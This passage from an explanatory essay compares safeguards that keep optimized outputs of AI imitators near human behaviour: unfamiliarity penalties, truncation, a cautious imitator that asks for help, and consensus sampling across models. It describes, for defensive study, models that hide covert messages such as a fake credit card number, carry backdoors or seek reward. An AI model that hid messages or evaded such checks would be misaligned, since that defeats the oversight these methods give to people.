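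Their experiments used the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious rule by 12.4%. The cautious rule did better in eight of the 12 combinations of test and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the cautious rule, because the experimenters used the best β for each combination but a fixed n for best-of-n.

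Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of rule is too conservative because it restrains all unusual outputs equally. Block also helped develop the earlier method. Their new method instead lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It predicts poorly on responses unlike those it trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's reward and picks the response with the highest result.

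They trained the small network only on a language model's answers to school mathematics questions from a dataset called GSM8K. They then tested it on new GSM8K questions, on harder mathematics, and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Least unfamiliar response |
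|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best because that model was so unreliable. In one example, a long wrong answer fell from near the top of the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th place, while a short correct answer rose from 976th to first.

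These are strong results for moderate n, but the method sets no limit on the density ratio. Yu and colleagues prove that it helps, but only in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of an output's features. The method can still select an error that looks familiar. Unexpectedly, larger versions of the small network predicted the features more accurately but were worse at selecting correct answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar responses.

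The method is also a weak safeguard for human-likeness because the small network learned from the model's own answers, so a familiar response is one typical of the imitator rather than of people. The method should still help against tail errors, which are by definition rare in the imitator's output. It does not prevent errors the imitator makes often, and it may penalize an unusual idea that a person would have had.

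### Removing unlikely words before selection

Developers can also exclude the imitator's least probable words before the scorer rates any samples. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the most probable next words until their probabilities add up to p, perhaps 95%. It drops the rest and scales up the remaining probabilities. Other methods keep a fixed number of words or drop every word below a certain probability.

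This would work very well if imitators erred only as the smoothing account describes. In the earlier example, each non-human word had a probability of about four in a million. Dropping every word below five in a million would remove all of them, along with a few very rare human words, and leave only words a person might write there.

Fluent errors are harder to remove because each word in them can be likely. If a false story takes 20 words and each has a probability of one half, the whole story has a probability of about one in a million. No reasonable cutoff would remove any of those words, so best-of-1,000,000 could still select the story. Fluent text by the wrong author also passes the cutoff, including the greeting-card writer's notes and chatbot text from the web.

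Truncation can even make such outputs more likely. When the program keeps 95% of the probability at each step, it makes every remaining word about 1.05 times as likely. Over 500 words, these factors multiply, as the limits did when the friend chose every sentence, and could make a text up to 140 billion times as likely as before. Most texts gain much less relative to one another, since the remaining alternatives gain too, but the original imitator's probabilities no longer usefully limit how likely a text can become.

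The method also rules out some human writing. If it excludes the word a person would have written even 1% of the time, it can produce only 0.7% of 500-word human texts. Truncated text is therefore more ordinary than human text at each word, but less varied overall. This fits the earlier finding that such text fools people but contains statistical clues that programs can use to detect it.

### An imitator that asks for help

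None of these safeguards limits how much probability the imitator gives to things no human does. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator to underestimate the probability of every action. The probability left over is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which it updates as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step, it keeps the models that still seem plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models of the woman remain plausible when the company sends her a free kettle:

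| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write her usual kind of letter | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Write a short formal letter | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Send a blank card | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask her what to write | | | 20% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the two models equally would send a blank card 2.5% of the time, and selection could raise that figure. The cautious imitator sends one only if the woman, when asked, chooses to.

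The guarantee depends on keeping the true model of the woman among the plausible ones. The imitator ranks the models from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models. Cohen and colleagues (2024, Theorem 3) restate a 2022 result that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times that model's starting weight.

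This holds because the true model is unlikely ever to lose much of its weight. The weighted average of all the models will sometimes predict the woman's actions better than the true model does, but there is at most a 1% chance that it ever gives her actions 100 times the probability that the true model gives them, however long she acts. So if the true model starts with a weight of one in 1,000, its weight has at least a 99% chance of never falling below one in 100,000, and setting α below that level gives the model at least the same chance of staying in the set.

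The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any system's log density ratio relative to the imitator is therefore at least as large as its ratio relative to the demonstrator, so a system within a KL limit of b from the imitator is also within b of the demonstrator (Theorem 4). If the demonstrator never takes an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and a system with any finite KL limit from the imitator cannot take it either.

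The same reasoning fixes the argument for best-of-n. A complete output's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the cautious imitator is no more likely than the woman to produce any given output without help. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it is for her, if n includes attempts the program abandons to ask for help. If the program kept drawing until it had n finished outputs, the maximum factor would be n divided by the share of attempts that finish.

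This also blocks the reward-seeking programs in Theorem 1, the earlier result about unfamiliar situations. Under the minimum rule, such a program can lower the probability of other actions, which makes the imitator ask for help more often, but it cannot raise the probability of seeking reward.

The imitator would be useless if it always asked, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. Asking must therefore become rare, though it may never stop. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

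A simulation demonstrated this with a travel agent who describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wants four features in particular proportions and leaves if the recommendations clearly follow different proportions. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

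The example is feasible because the program can list every model. Nobody can list every possible model of a person writing text, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate the method in practice was an open question. Training several networks and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start. But Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If every network wrongly assigns a high probability to a blank card, taking the minimum does not help. No computer can run Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 design exactly either.

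Even an exact version would have limits. The true demonstrator has to be among the possible models, and someone has to be available to answer the imitator's questions. If the plausible models disagree completely, the lowest probabilities are all zero and the imitator can only ask. The guarantee also covers whoever produced the training data, so the imitator may still copy the neighbor's notes if they are in the box. Cohen and colleagues add that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

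### Requiring several models to agree

A related method works with existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, their program picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes the probability that every model gives to that output and accepts it with probability

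(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the outputs of R rounds in a row, it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three imitators of the woman and s is 2. If all three give a note a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the program always accepts it. If one gives a note about the seaside holiday a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the other two give it 10⁻⁴⁶, the program accepts it about three times in a million. When s is 1, the program uses only the lowest probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does the same, but for single steps instead of whole outputs.

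Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. This holds for any definition of harm, even one nobody has written down. If two imitators each insult the aunt once in a million notes, the risk with ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, even if the third always insults her. Choosing the best of 100 such outputs raises the limit to one in 1,000.

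The comparison is still with the safest models, not with people. Imitators trained on similar data may all make the same error, such as inventing the same holiday, and their agreement then offers no protection. Agreement helps most when errors are specific to one model, such as those caused by a planted backdoor.

The drawback is that the program often gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the program fails to answer at most 35% of the time after ten rounds and at most 1% after 44. But allowing 44 rounds also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. When language models write text, overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so agreement is more practical for short answers,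 such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images that can invisibly hide a number. Two of three sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling did not return one for any of 30 prompts, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the third put all its probability on its own image.

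In a simpler test with 64-bit strings, the method suppressed long hidden messages but not one-bit messages, which the safe sources also produced by chance about half the time.

The method also rejects good outputs that only one model can produce. Kalai and colleagues consider this drawback unavoidable, because a model that is much more brilliant than the others could also be the malicious one.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes the need to withhold answers. After R rejections, its program returns one of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. This adds to the risk limit the probability of reaching this fallback multiplied by the probability that the fallback is harmful. The paper treats the added term as negligible when there are enough rounds. But if each round has only a one-in-1,000 chance of acceptance, a program limited to ten rounds uses the fallback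 99% of the time, and the guarantee offers almost no protection.
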